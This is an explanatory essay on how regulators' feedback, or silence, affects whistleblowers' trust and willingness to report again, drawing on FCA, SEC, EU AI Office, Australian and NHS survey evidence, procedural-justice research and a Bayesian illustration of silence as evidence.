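# Feedback to Whistleblowers and Its Effect on Trust and Future Reporting

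## What feedback to a whistleblower is

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through work. Feedback is what the recipient of the report tells the whistleblower about what it has done in response, and why. Many regulators tell whistleblowers very little, by law or by policy. Critics argue that this silence leads people to stop reporting or take their evidence to the press. Most of the evidence on this claim comes from finance, health care and public services.

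In a typical case, an employee of a loan company notices that the interest rates on its website contradict each other and tells a manager. The manager thanks them, but nothing changes. The employee then writes to the financial regulator and gets an automatic reply with a reference number. Seven months later, the employee can report again, drop the matter or call a journalist, but has heard nothing that would help them choose.

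Debra Katz and Michael Filoromo, American lawyers who represent whistleblowers, describe much the same sequence in *Being a Whistleblower Is Hard Enough. SEC Policies Make It Harder* (Bloomberg Law, 2024). An employee reports to the company's ethics hotline, nothing comes of it, and the employee sends a tip to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. The SEC issues a reference number, and in the lawyers' experience many whistleblowers never hear from it again. Katz and Filoromo are advocates and give no figures. But their account is consistent with the SEC's own *Investor Bulletin*, which states that enforcement staff give no updates on pending investigations and that these often last months or even years.

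*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known whistleblowers whose cases began between 1978 and 2020. Half made their first report inside their organisation, but at least 83% had gone outside it by their last report. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their reports. The cases came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample leaves out nearly everyone who gave up after a first report went unanswered, and it probably makes going outside look more common than it is.

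In the loan example, the manager is an internal channel, meaning any route for raising a concern inside the employer, such as a hotline or the board. The regulator is the recipient agency, a public body outside the employer that receives whistleblowers' reports. A call to the journalist would be a public disclosure, which means telling the press or the public at large. Beri and Baker use "external" for both the regulator and the newspaper. This makes the term less useful for studying silent regulators, because it doesn't distinguish an employee who has just entered the official system by turning from a manager to a regulator from one who has given up on that system and turned to a newspaper.

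*Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) starts from a 1985 definition by the management scholars Near and Miceli, in which whistleblowers disclose wrongdoing "to persons or organizations that may be able to effect action". This definition includes the hope of action, and feedback is often the only way a whistleblower can find out whether any action followed.

Agencies have their own reasons to care what whistleblowers think of them. Employees see much more of a firm than an inspector, who sees what it files and what it shows on a visit. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. The typical fraud had run for 12 months before anyone detected it. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and 55% of the tips came from employees. These were mostly frauds against the employer, and many of the tips presumably went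 to the employer too, so the figures show how much insiders know rather than how much regulators hear. But regulators also want this knowledge. The European Commission hopes to learn of violations that "might otherwise go undetected" through its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, an online channel for people with a professional connection to AI providers.

### Three kinds of feedback

Feedback is what the recipient of a report tells the whistleblower about the follow-up and the reasons for it. Follow-up is what the recipient does to check the report and deal with the problem, which can include questioning the firm, prosecuting it or closing the case. Both definitions are slightly simplified from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019).

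The loan example has a real counterpart. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, describes it in the FCA's *Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022* (2023). A whistleblower reported that a small firm was mis-selling loans. FCA supervisors looked at the firm's website, confirmed that the interest rates on it were contradictory, and instructed the firm to publish the correct one. Here are three messages that an agency could send in such a case, with invented wording:

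- Acknowledgement: "We have received your report. Your reference number is 4471."
- Progress update: "A specialist team is now reviewing your report."
- Outcome notice: "We found contradictory loan rates on the firm's website and told the firm to correct them."

An acknowledgement is a notice that the report has arrived. It includes no judgment of the report's merits, and a computer can send it. The SEC's online portal sends one immediately, but people who submit the paper form by mail or fax get no acknowledgement letter, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). European lawmakers reasonably list acknowledgement as a duty separate from feedback, since it contains no information about follow-up. It still belongs on the same scale as feedback because it is the only message some whistleblowers receive.

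A progress update is a notice about the state of an open case, and it can contain very little information. People who report to San Francisco's whistleblower programme get no notifications, but they can use a tracking number to look up their case's status. The City of San Francisco's *Whistleblower report status* page explains the four possible labels: submitted, under investigation, manager review, and closed. "Under investigation" may mean that the programme is investigating or that it has passed the report to another department. "Closed" means that the investigation is over, and the label is the same whether the city confirmed or rejected the allegation.

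An update can be useful without discussing the evidence. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, published in the European criminal-law journal eucrim, lists the messages promised by the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that runs the tool. The office has promised to confirm receipt within seven working days and to tell the whistleblower within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the case. Feedback on follow-up is due within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. The message about competence is easy to send and reveals nothing about any investigation, but a whistleblower who learns in the third week that the office cannot take the case can go to the right agency immediately.

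When a case closes, the agency sends an outcome notice stating what it did or did not do and, as far as possible, why. These notices also vary a lot, and some contain little detail. The City of Edinburgh Council's *Whistleblowing investigation guide* warns whistleblowers that confidentiality may limit their feedback to three facts: the investigation has concluded, the council has scrutinised the outcome, and it will now carry out the investigator's recommendations. This is more than San Francisco's "closed", since the whistleblower learns that there were recommendations, but they have to guess what those were and whether they related to the original complaint.

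### Why acting and replying come apart

An agency can take a report seriously and still reply badly to the whistleblower. At the FCA, different people investigate and give feedback, according to its *Whistleblowing* guidance. A dedicated whistleblowing team takes the report, removes the whistleblower's identity, sends an acknowledgement and passes the information to the teams that know the firm. Those teams assess it, investigate and decide whether to act. They report the outcome to the whistleblowing team, which gives the whistleblower feedback and closes the case. The whistleblower's only contact at the agency is therefore someone who does not investigate and may know little more than the whistleblower until the outcome comes back. The FCA warns at the outset that it cannot give regular substantive updates.

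A report can also seem neglected when it has succeeded. When the FCA orders a firm to fix something, it keeps the whistleblower's case open until the firm has finished. That may take a very long time if the remedy is a new computer system, and it is hard to tell from outside the agency whether it is supervising the work or has lost the file.

A complaint about the FCA shows what this is like for the person waiting. The whistleblower had alleged money laundering at a financial firm and, about a year and a half after first contacting the FCA, still did not know what it had done. The FCA replied that the information "has been properly considered" and that it could not discuss what its supervisors might have done. The UK's Complaints Commissioner (2024), who reviews complaints about financial regulators, read the internal files and confirmed that FCA staff had promptly logged the report and passed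 it on, and that the supervisors had considered it. The whistleblower could not tell from the reply that it was true, because an agency that had ignored the report could have sent the same letter.

If every whistleblower receives the same reply, none of them can learn from it whether their own report led to action. In 2023 the FCA reported that about a third of the cases it had closed since January 2022 had led to action, anything from writing to the firm to enforcement. Suppose it had sent every whistleblower the same sentence about proper consideration. Someone who knew the overall figure would put the chance of action in their case at one in three both before and after reading the letter. A courteous reply may leave the whistleblower feeling better treated, but it is not evidence that anyone acted.

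Much of the silence is deliberate. The SEC's *Filing Guidance and Confidentiality* (2017) explains that the agency investigates in confidence to preserve the integrity of the process and to protect people who may face unfounded charges. The concern about integrity is largely about tipping off, which means letting the subject of an investigation learn of it early enough to hide evidence or identify the source. In a small firm, a pointed question about one loan product may identify the employee who complained. The FCA therefore sometimes approaches firms indirectly, so that they do not realise a whistleblower prompted the inquiry. UK law separately restricts how it may share the confidential information it collects.

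Workload probably also limits feedback, though agencies mention it less. The SEC received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals in its 2024 fiscal year, and Beri and Baker cite critics who put the staff sifting them at 30 to 50 people. On those figures, each person handles 500 or more a year, which would make it hard to give everyone an individual explanation even when nothing about the case is secret.

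### What silence might change, and how to tell

Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, advises regulators to agree with each whistleblower how often they will be in touch. In its guide for regulators, the charity argues that a whistleblower who knows when to expect a response is less likely to approach another body or the media. It also warns that repeated mishandling damages trust and leaves regulators with fewer sources. These claims are based on practitioners' experience rather than research, but they cover the three outcomes that matter here: trust in the agency, willingness to report again, and public disclosure.

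Trust and future reporting do not always change together. An employee who thinks the regulator is useless may still report to it next time because there is nobody else, and one who trusts it completely may call a journalist because the danger is urgent. Two people who say they would never go back to the regulator may also have different plans, since one may intend to keep quiet and the other to go to a reporter.

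Each outcome also has its own measurement problems. Trust is a belief, so researchers have to ask about it, ideally by asking whether people think the agency is competent and would act. Agencies often ask whether people were satisfied instead. Satisfaction depends on both the quality of the reply and the result of the case, so a whistleblower who wanted a prosecution may resent even a full and honest explanation of why there was none. Satisfaction is also not enough to predict whether people will report again. In the FCA's small survey, most respondents were dissatisfied, yet about half said they would report to it again.

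Willingness to report again can mean a stated intention or an actual second report. Intentions are easy to collect, but second reports are rare because most people do not come across serious wrongdoing twice. Agencies also cannot reliably count second reports when whistleblowers stay anonymous, as the FCA says about a third of its own do. Public disclosure is visible when a newspaper prints the story, but may leave no trace if the journalist decides not to run it.

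In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 26 samples with 18,781 people in total. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly linked to the intention to blow the whistle than to actually doing it. This suggests that surveys of intention overstate how strongly the factors they study are linked to actual whistleblowing.

Oelrich studied both groups together, in a sample of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia, and reached a partly opposite result. People who had suspected a significant economic crime at their company said whether they had reported it, and everyone else said how likely they would be to report an imagined one. The same workplace factors mattered in both groups, but they mattered more in real cases. On a five-point scale, each extra point of fear was associated with a drop of 0.32 points in actual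 reporting but only 0.08 points in intended reporting. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because actual reporting was scored as either 1 or 5, while intentions could fall anywhere in between. When Oelrich compared real cases with only the firmest intentions to report or not report, the difference in the effect of fear was no longer statistically significant. This evidence suggests that surveys of intentions are fairly good at identifying what matters to whistleblowers but poor at measuring how much it matters. Both studies concern the decision to report in general, so applying them to a second report after the first got no response is an extrapolation.

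Oelrich's measure of fear combines three questions. Two are about harm to the employee, through consequences at work or a leaked identity, and the third is about fear that the case would not be thoroughly investigated. This third fear is closer to expected futility, the belief that a report would change nothing. Months without a reply from a regulator could plausibly produce it in someone who had no fear of reprisal.

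## Why a missing reply could change what people do next

A whistleblower who hears nothing for months might give up, try again or call a journalist. The economist Albert Hirschman described this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when a firm, organisation or state gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes brands. Voice means trying to change things instead, through anything from a private complaint to a public campaign. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people delay exit and keep using their voice while they think it might work.

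In the loan example, dropping the matter would be exit, and writing to the regulator again would be voice. Calling a journalist combines the two, because the employee leaves the official system but still tries to get the loans corrected. Someone who goes to the press may therefore have lost faith in the agency but be as determined as before. The agency can learn about that person from press coverage, but it may never learn about the people who gave up.

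Governments and firms often don't heed what people tell them. Hirschman assumed they would, according to *Listen Closely*, a Public Books essay on his book at 50. *How difficulties in upward vertical voice lead to lateral voice* describes a Chinese hospital where staff raised problems with one another instead of with managers, partly because managers had not responded in the past.

The three main explanations for why silence might change what people do next are that it suggests the agency is doing nothing, that it feels unfair, and that it frustrates people whom the agency had invited to speak. A rival explanation is that whistleblowers care about whether the agency acts, and care about replies only because they show whether it has.

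### Silence as evidence

Whistleblowers usually cannot see an agency's follow-up, so they have to judge the agency by what reaches them. If negligent agencies are silent more often than diligent ones, silence is evidence of negligence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, gives how much that silence should change a whistleblower's view of the agency. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

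Suppose a whistleblower thinks there is a 60% chance that the agency is diligent. They also believe that diligent agencies stay silent half the time, perhaps because of secrecy rules or workload, and that negligent ones stay silent 95% of the time. Now imagine 100 agencies that fit this description. Sixty are diligent, and 30 of those stay silent. Forty are negligent, and 38 of those stay silent. Only 30 of the 68 silent agencies are diligent, so silence lowers the whistleblower's confidence from 60% to 44%. As a formula:

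P(diligent | silence) = (0.60 × 0.50) ÷ (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 0.30 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.44

How far confidence drops depends on how much the rates of silence differ between diligent and negligent agencies. If every agency is always silent, silence is no evidence either way, and confidence stays at 60%. The rates differ most when agencies promise to reply. Suppose that, after such a promise, diligent agencies fail to reply only 5% of the time and negligent ones 60% of the time.

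| What the whistleblower believes | Confidence after a reply | Confidence after silence |
|---|---|---|
| No promise: diligent agencies are silent 50% of the time, negligent ones 95% | 94% | 44% |
| Every agency is always silent | No replies | 60% |
| Replies promised: diligent agencies are silent 5% of the time, negligent ones 60% | 78% | 11% |

In this model, a regulator that never replies to anyone neither loses nor gains trust, because whistleblowers can't tell whether it handled their reports well or badly. A promise to reply makes it possible to gain trust, but it also makes a missed reply more damaging. Silence cuts confidence to 11% after a promise, compared with 44% without one. Even a diligent agency that fails to send 5% of the replies it promised will cut those whistleblowers' confidence to 11%.

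Promising replies makes it easier for whistleblowers to distinguish diligent agencies from negligent ones, but it does not raise their average confidence. In the last row of the table, 73 out of 100 agencies reply and 27 do not, and average confidence is still 60%. At a diligent agency, 95% of whistleblowers end up with 78% confidence, while at a negligent one, 60% end up with 11%. A diligent agency therefore has good reason to promise replies if it can keep the promise.

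The calculation depends on what whistleblowers believe about agencies, and those beliefs may be wrong. Someone who knows that the SEC gives no updates on pending investigations should stay close to 60% after months of silence, while someone who doesn't know this may assume neglect and drop to 44%. An agency that cannot give feedback can limit the damage by telling whistleblowers in advance that nobody gets any.

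A loss of confidence also does not always change behaviour. The fall from 60% to 44% would stop a whistleblower who will report again only if the agency is more likely than not to be diligent. But if reporting is easy and safe, a 30% chance of diligence might be enough for someone to report again, even though they think less of the agency. This may partly explain why so many people in the FCA's survey would report to it again despite widespread dissatisfaction.

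Repeated silence may do more harm than this arithmetic suggests. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* links a workplace climate of silence with learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because nothing they did before made a difference. A whistleblower in that state has given up on reporting in general, so they might not approach a better agency either.

### Fair treatment and reasons

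People may also resent silence because it is unfair, whatever it suggests about the agency's work. In 1975 Thibaut and Walker proposed that litigants' satisfaction with a decision depends partly on whether they think the process was fair. Tyler (1988) reported in *What is procedural justice?* that their data and later research strongly supported this. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler went further in a book reviewing the field. According to Duke University's summary of it, *Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*, they concluded that judgements of fairness often affect people's reactions to authorities more than outcomes do.

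According to Platow and Huo (2013), having a say has material value to people because it can help them get what they want, and symbolic value because it confirms that they are group members in good standing. The idea of symbolic value comes from Lind and Tyler's group-value model. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) explain that people consider a procedure fair when it reassures them that the group will not exclude them or treat them as second-class. In *Decision Makers and Decision Recipients*, Sivasubramaniam and Heuer describe the signs people look for, which include a trustworthy authority, a neutral procedure and respect for their rights. A whistleblower who has risked their job may take months of silence as a sign that the agency sees them as a nuisance.

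Explanations can also change how people respond to an unfavourable decision. Greenberg (1990) studied manufacturing plants that temporarily cut pay by 15%. Employee theft rose during the cut, but it rose less where managers explained the reasons thoroughly and sensitively. The cut was the same size, so the difference came from how managers handled it. In *An integrative framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) found that fair procedures make the most difference to people who get an unfavourable outcome. If this is also true of whistleblowers, an agency should take the most care over its explanation when it has decided not to act.

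These findings may not apply to whistleblowers. Litigants and employees facing a pay cut have a direct stake in the decision and learn the outcome, whereas a whistleblower is more like a witness and may never learn the result. The group-value model also depends on a sense of belonging, so an employee who sees the regulator as acting for a society they are part of should mind its silence more than one who sees it as a distant office.

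The basic effect is well established, though. MacCoun (2005) reviews a literature that had grown by more than 600 articles since Lind and Tyler's book, and describes how central procedural justice has become to the study of law and society. But MacCoun warns that people's concern for fair treatment makes them easier to manipulate. A regulator could exploit this by sending considerate letters while doing very little.

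### Being invited to speak and then ignored

An agency that advertises a hotline leads people to expect that someone will listen. If it then ignores their reports, they may end up angrier than if it had never asked. The management researcher Karen Harlos studied this problem in workplaces. *Organizational injustice and its resistance using voice and silence* draws on interviews with 32 employees from different organisations about 33 cases of injustice, and on 30 archived complaints that other employees had made through a government-sponsored scheme. In later work on why complaint systems fail, Harlos described a "deaf-ear syndrome", in which organisations do not respond to complaints, and "frustration effects", in which a complaint system increases the discontent it was supposed to relieve. The interviewees had chosen experiences they considered unjust, so this research can help explain how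 frustration arises but not how common it is.

Ordinary consultation can go wrong in a similar way. strategy+business (2011) summarises a study of "pseudo voice", in which managers ask for employees' views with no intention of using them. Employees who notice this are likely to stop offering input and to clash with their colleagues. Gaskell (2025), in *Brain power*, uses the term "voice veneer" for this kind of show of listening, which leaves employees disillusioned when no action follows. Disneyland's puppeteers campaigned for a union, but more replies would not have solved their problem, because puppet shows had largely disappeared from the park by the time their contract expired in 2020.

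Frustrated people and resigned people may both stay silent for a while, but they are likely to behave differently later. Pinder and Harlos (2001), in *Employee silence*, call these states quiescence and acquiescence. Quiescent employees are angry or afraid, but they know they have alternatives and have not given up. Acquiescent employees have come to accept their situation as normal, a state close to expected futility. *I feel I have no voice*, on hospital doctors in Ireland, describes this state as the silence of workers who want a say but do not expect it to change anything.

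Psych Safety's *Employee Silence* summarises Pinder and Harlos's argument that a small event can prompt quiescent people to speak, but only a large and public one moves acquiescent people. Their example is the Canadian military in 1998, when the first published accounts of assault and harassment led to many further allegations. They had no data of their own and offered the case as an illustration, not as evidence. If their model is right, and an agency ignores reports from two whistleblowers, the angry, quiescent one may need only a call from a journalist to go public, while the resigned, acquiescent one may say nothing until somebody else's story is in the news.

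In *When Voice Matters*, Bashshur and Oc reviewed research on employee voice across several fields and described its effects as rather mixed, so it would be wrong to conclude that asking people to speak usually backfires. The frustration explanation applies to people who expected a response and did not get one.

### The possibility that only action matters

A simpler explanation is that whistleblowers want the problem fixed, and feedback matters to them only as a way to learn whether it has been. Some whistleblowers have said they wanted action. On this view, the employee in the loan example is unhappy because the firm is still misleading its customers, or because the employee assumes it is. If so, an agency with spare money should spend it on investigators rather than on staff to write letters.

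Much of the research on silence at work cannot show whether employees stop speaking up because they got no reply or because nothing changed, since organisations that fail to reply often fail to act as well. For example, *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* lists a routine failure "to act on or respond to" employees' suggestions as a single cause of silence.

This explanation also implies that honest feedback could reduce trust. If the FCA told every whistleblower what had happened, about two-thirds would learn that it had taken no action, including some who had probably been hoping that it had.

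The learning explanation also treats a reply as a source of information, but in this case the whistleblower wants to know whether the agency does its job. An agency can do its job well and still find no grounds to act. To a whistleblower who cares only about action, a careful investigation that leads to no action is worth no more than a careless one.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different predictions about three situations, shown in order in the columns of the table below. In the first, the regulator sends an empty reply, stating only that it has considered the report. In the second, it sends a reasoned refusal, explaining that staff checked the loan rates, found that they complied with the rules and will take no action. In the third, the regulator makes the firm correct its rates but never tells the whistleblower.

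| Explanation | Empty reply | Reasoned refusal | Good outcome never communicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Little effect, since a negligent agency could send the same letter | Trust rises if the details show that someone checked | Trust falls, but recovers if the whistleblower notices the correction |
| Fairness | A respectful letter helps a little, but the lack of reasons limits the benefit | Trust rises despite the disappointing result | Resentment remains even if the whistleblower notices the correction |
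| Frustration | No benefit, and more anger if the letter looks like a brush-off | Anger falls, because the agency has clearly listened | Anger grows, and the whistleblower may go public before noticing the correction |
| Only action matters | No effect | No benefit, and possibly harm because it ends any hope of action | Trust falls only while the whistleblower thinks nothing has happened |

The best way to test whether whistleblowers care only about action is to compare those who learn only that the agency will not act with those who also learn why. If those who got reasons are more willing to report again, action cannot be all that they care about. King (2015), in *Voice Resilience*, asked a similar question about employees whose suggestions had been turned down.

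That comparison does not separate learning from fairness, because good reasons can both inform people and show them respect. A courteous letter with no information is a better test, because it should improve trust only if people value the courtesy itself. Another test is whether whistleblowers resent an agency that corrected the problem without telling them. Once they discover the correction, they know the agency acted, so any remaining resentment is probably about how it treated them.

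Frustration is harder to isolate, because researchers must compare people whom an agency invited to report and then ignored with similar people whom it never invited. They can set this up in an experiment on replies, but real agencies that accept reports nearly always ask for reports.

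## Surveys of people who reported and people who stayed silent

In January 2022 the FCA asked some whistleblowers who had reported to it how it had treated them. The survey was tiny, but it is unusually direct evidence on how people react to a regulator that tells them little, because most of the larger surveys cover reports to employers.

### The FCA's whistleblowers

The FCA's whistleblowing team invited 68 recent whistleblowers to complete an online questionnaire, choosing people who had dealt with different members of the team. Twenty-one completed it, and three more answered some of it. Thirteen of the 21 said they had come to the FCA after making an internal complaint that was ignored, so some of the respondents' frustration may have started at work.

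Fifteen of the 21 whistleblowers were dissatisfied with how the FCA had handled their report, four were neutral and two were satisfied, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Akin Gump's *The FCA Pledges to Improve Its Whistleblowing Framework* notes that eight said they were unlikely to report to the FCA again or definitely would not. Just over half said they would report again.

| What the FCA asked about | People who answered | Result |
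|---|---|---|
| How well it explained confidentiality | 21 | 1 said "not well" |
| How well it explained what would happen to the report | 19 | 9 said "not well" |
| Final feedback | 9 | 8 dissatisfied |
| Handling of the report overall | 21 | 15 dissatisfied |
| Reporting to the FCA again | 21 | 8 unlikely or unwilling |

The answers about confidentiality suggest that respondents were not criticising everything the FCA did. They thought it had explained how it would protect their identity, but many thought it had not explained what would happen to their report. The FCA concluded that respondents were satisfied with its initial communication. That is a generous interpretation, because nine of the 19 chose the lowest rating.

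Few of these people had received no reply at all. The FCA chose whistleblowers who should have received regular progress updates, and 17 of the 21 had accepted its offer to send them. Most did not find the updates reassuring. One complaint was that they "didn't say if the FCA was investigating or not". The survey is therefore better evidence about uninformative replies than about silence.

Eight of the nine people who had received final feedback were not content, which is evidence against the idea that any reply is enough to satisfy whistleblowers. Respondents had expected a report on what the FCA had done, and some complained that they got no explanation and no chance to discuss the result.

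A fuller letter might not have satisfied them. The FCA asked whether the final outcome had met their expectations, so some may have objected to the decision rather than the letter. The nine may also have had worse news than most. The supervisory cases the FCA closed that year took 12.25 months on average, so cases already closed when the survey went out were probably quicker than usual. Quick cases probably include more in which the FCA took no action, because a case stays open while a firm fixes a problem.

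Some people who ruled out another report complained about feedback, saying they had "no idea what has been done", while others said that the FCA had taken no action. The FCA sees a direct connection between the two complaints, in line with the learning explanation. This is plausible but also convenient for the FCA, because it implies that its letters were at fault rather than its investigations.

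Eight of 21 is 38%, but with so few answers, the share of similar whistleblowers who would not go back could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 59% (95% confidence interval, Wilson's method). That range assumes the 21 were a random sample of the FCA's whistleblowers, but the FCA picked the 68, and 47 of them did not complete the questionnaire.

### Waiting for an outcome

Twelve of the 21 had not yet received final feedback, and the FCA's backlog helps explain why. On 20 April 2022 it was still assessing 801 (77%) of the 1,041 reports it had received in the year to March. Some of those reports were only weeks old, so older ones are a better guide to the delay. Akin Gump cites figures from May 2022, when the FCA was still assessing 149 (13%) of the 1,179 reports it had received in 2019 and 304 (28%) of the 1,075 from 2020.

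Thomson Reuters reported the FCA's reply that staff were working on the cases "under assessment". That may well be true, but someone who reported in 2019 could have waited more than two years without an outcome notice because there was no outcome to announce. The survey cannot show how much of the dissatisfaction came from such delays. Some people might have preferred a faster investigation to a longer letter.

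The FCA promised to survey every whistleblower when it closed their case. As of September 2024 it had run no further survey across all its whistleblowers, according to its *Information on whistle-blowers* (2024), but it had spent six months trying out more detailed closing letters and had asked the recipients what they thought of them. The FCA refused to release their answers, arguing that publication could harm its work as a regulator. Those answers might show whether whistleblowers value a better explanation when the decision stays the same.

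### Information and outcomes in Australia

An Australian research project called Whistling While They Work surveyed far more people, though mostly about reports to their employers. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008) describes two of its surveys. One covered 7,663 employees of 118 public agencies in 2006 and 2007. The other was a more detailed survey of people who had reported wrongdoing in 15 of those agencies between 2002 and 2004 and who volunteered to take part.

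The volunteers rated how well they had been kept informed of the outcome of their report and how satisfied they were with that outcome. The two ratings were closely linked.

| How well informed the person felt | People | Not at all satisfied with the outcome | At least somewhat satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 57 | 86% | 4% |
| Not very | 35 | 57% | 9% |
| Somewhat or better | 44 | 34% | 45% |

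Good results may partly explain why people who received information were more satisfied, because an agency has more reason to share good news. Satisfaction depended heavily on the results. Of the 24 people whose reports led to effective action, 54% were at least somewhat satisfied, compared with 16% of those whose reports investigators confirmed but where the action was ineffective. None of the 21 people who were unsure of the outcome were satisfied.

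Information probably made some difference to satisfaction apart from the result of the report, although Brown's numbers are too small to say how much. A rough calculation can test the alternative, that satisfaction depended only on the result. In that case, the well-informed group of 44 would be most satisfied if it included all 24 people whose reports led to effective action and 20 whose reports led to ineffective action. About 16 of the 44 would then be satisfied, compared with the actual 20. Results alone could therefore produce most of the pattern, but only if agencies had chosen whom to keep well informed almost entirely by result, which is unlikely.

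Learning the outcome helped much less when investigators had found no wrongdoing. Of the people told this, 77% were not at all satisfied, compared with 81% of those who were unsure what had happened. This resembles the FCA's result and fits the view that whistleblowers mainly want action. However, the groups contained only 26 and 21 people, and the figures do not separate people who were given reasons from those told only the result, so they cannot show whether giving reasons helps.

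The managers and case-handlers surveyed seem to have misjudged what whistleblowers wanted. While 96% thought that whistleblowers saw fair treatment as very important, only 45% thought the same about having the complaint confirmed. Officials who hold this view may write courteous letters that leave out what whistleblowers mainly want to know, which is whether they were right.

### Willingness to report again

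Most Australian employees who had reported wrongdoing said they were at least somewhat likely to do it again, including 91% of those in the large survey and 68% of the volunteers. Brown notes that people were more likely to volunteer if the experience was still a major part of their lives, so the volunteers' answers are probably too gloomy. The large survey's answers are probably too positive, because it reached only people who still worked for their agency and missed anyone who had left because of what happened.

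Treatment at work was strongly linked to whether people said they would report again. In the large survey, 94% of people whose managers and co-workers had treated them the same or better after the report said they would, compared with 59% of those whom both groups had treated badly. Bad treatment by managers was also more common when an investigation brought no positive result. An employee whose report brought no positive result may therefore refuse to report again because of retaliation, and researchers who asked only about feedback would wrongly attribute that refusal to a lack of feedback.

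A second round of the Australian project suggests that this problem is common. It covered 17,778 people in 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand, including 5,055 who had raised concerns about wrongdoing. Brown (2019), in *Clean as a whistle*, warns that the sample was probably not representative, because most of the organisations were already strongly interested in handling whistleblowing well. Even so, according to Third Sector's *An overwhelming 81 per cent of whistleblowers face negative repercussions*, 42% of whistleblowers said they had been treated unfairly.

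The most recent large set of answers comes from the National Health Service (NHS) in England, where health workers can take concerns to Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, usually inside their own organisation. Guardians' duties include making sure that those who speak up get feedback. From April to September 2025, workers raised 18,113 cases with guardians, and 74.1% of the 5,304 workers who gave feedback on the process said they would speak up again, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026). The report is the last before the office's planned closure in June 2026.

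That share had been stable, at 79.8% in 2023/24, according to NHS England, and 80% in 2024/25, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up data*. The fall may be real, but the office introduced a new records system in April 2025, which could have changed who gave feedback or how guardians recorded it.

| Survey | Who answered | Would report again |
|---|---|---|
| FCA, 2022 | 21 of the 68 people invited | Just over half |
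| Australian public employees, 2006–07 | 2,064 current employees who had reported | 91% at least somewhat likely |
| Australian volunteers | 208 people who had reported | 68% at least somewhat likely |
| NHS guardians, April to September 2025 | 5,304 workers, from 18,113 cases | 74% |

The guardians, who have a duty to arrange feedback, are hard to compare with the FCA, which gave little. The guardians mostly hear about colleagues' behaviour and staff wellbeing, while the FCA hears about financial misconduct. The wording of the questions also differed.

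Missing answers are still a problem in the guardians' data, despite the large numbers. The true share who would speak up again could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the people who gave no feedback would, to 92%, if all of them would. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who gave up on the process may well have ignored the request for feedback too, which would make the reported share too high. The bias can also run the other way, as it did among the Australian volunteers, where the angriest people were the keenest to answer.

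All of these figures are stated intentions, and none records an actual second report.

### Reasons for staying silent

Many people who see wrongdoing never report it. In a 2026 survey by the New Zealand Ombudsman, 24% of people said they had witnessed serious wrongdoing at work. Only 37% of those had made a protected disclosure, meaning a report covered by the country's whistleblowing law. A year earlier, half had done so.

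One of the main reasons witnesses give for staying silent is that they expect reporting to achieve nothing. In 1983 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees the federal civil service, found that 69% of federal employees who knew of misconduct had not reported it. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that nothing would be done to correct the problem, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. GPO's *Blowing the Whistle*, a summary of the board's 1992 and 2010 surveys, similarly states that employees are more likely to report wrongdoing if they believe that managers want to hear about it and will deal with it.

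Employees who stayed silent in Canada and Australia also cited futility more often than fear. *The Sound of Silence*, a report by Canada's Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, found that among public servants who had kept quiet about inappropriate behaviour, 54% thought speaking up would make no difference and 45% feared reprisal. In Brown's 2008 Australian study, 38% of the 2,981 silent employees whose job did not require them to report thought nothing would be done. Their second most common reason was fear of reprisal from any source, at 24%.

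All three surveys covered public employees, who may have safer jobs than most. Fear was common among American workers more generally. CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012) reports that in a 2011 survey by the Ethics Resource Center, a US research group, 46% of those who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet cited fear of retaliation. People could often give several reasons, so the same person may have thought that a report would achieve nothing and also feared losing their job over it.

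The results were similar for the Australian employees who did report, who rated the importance of various reasons for reporting from 1 to 4. The belief that a report would correct the problem scored 3.1, while the expectation of support from management scored 2.8 and legal protection 2.4. Managers guessed that legal protection would score 3.1. This suggests that organisations may put too much effort into promising protection and too little into showing that reports correct problems.

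These surveys only indirectly support the conclusion that organisations should reply to whistleblowers, though they are often cited as evidence for it. A person can expect nothing to happen without ever having had a report ignored. Only 7% of the silent Australian employees cited a bad experience of their own with reporting, and 8% cited other people's bad experiences, compared with 38% who thought that nothing would be done. The true numbers could be higher, because some people might not describe being ignored as a "bad experience". Still, most of the employees who thought nothing would be done seem to have formed that expectation in some other way, perhaps by watching how their managers dealt with everyday problems or because the wrongdoer was a manager.

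"Nothing would have been done" is also a comfortable reason to give afterwards, because it puts the blame on the organisation rather than on the employee's own fear or indifference. Brown similarly points out that employees who say they lacked evidence may be telling the truth or making an excuse.

### Feeling safe but expecting nothing

The NHS Staff Survey shows that fear and a sense of futility are separate concerns across a whole workforce. Between September and November 2025, 766,285 people answered it, a response rate of 49%. According to the NHS (2026), 60% of staff felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only 48% were confident that their organisation would address it. At least 12% of staff must therefore have felt safe without being confident of action, and better protection from retaliation would do little to persuade them to speak up.

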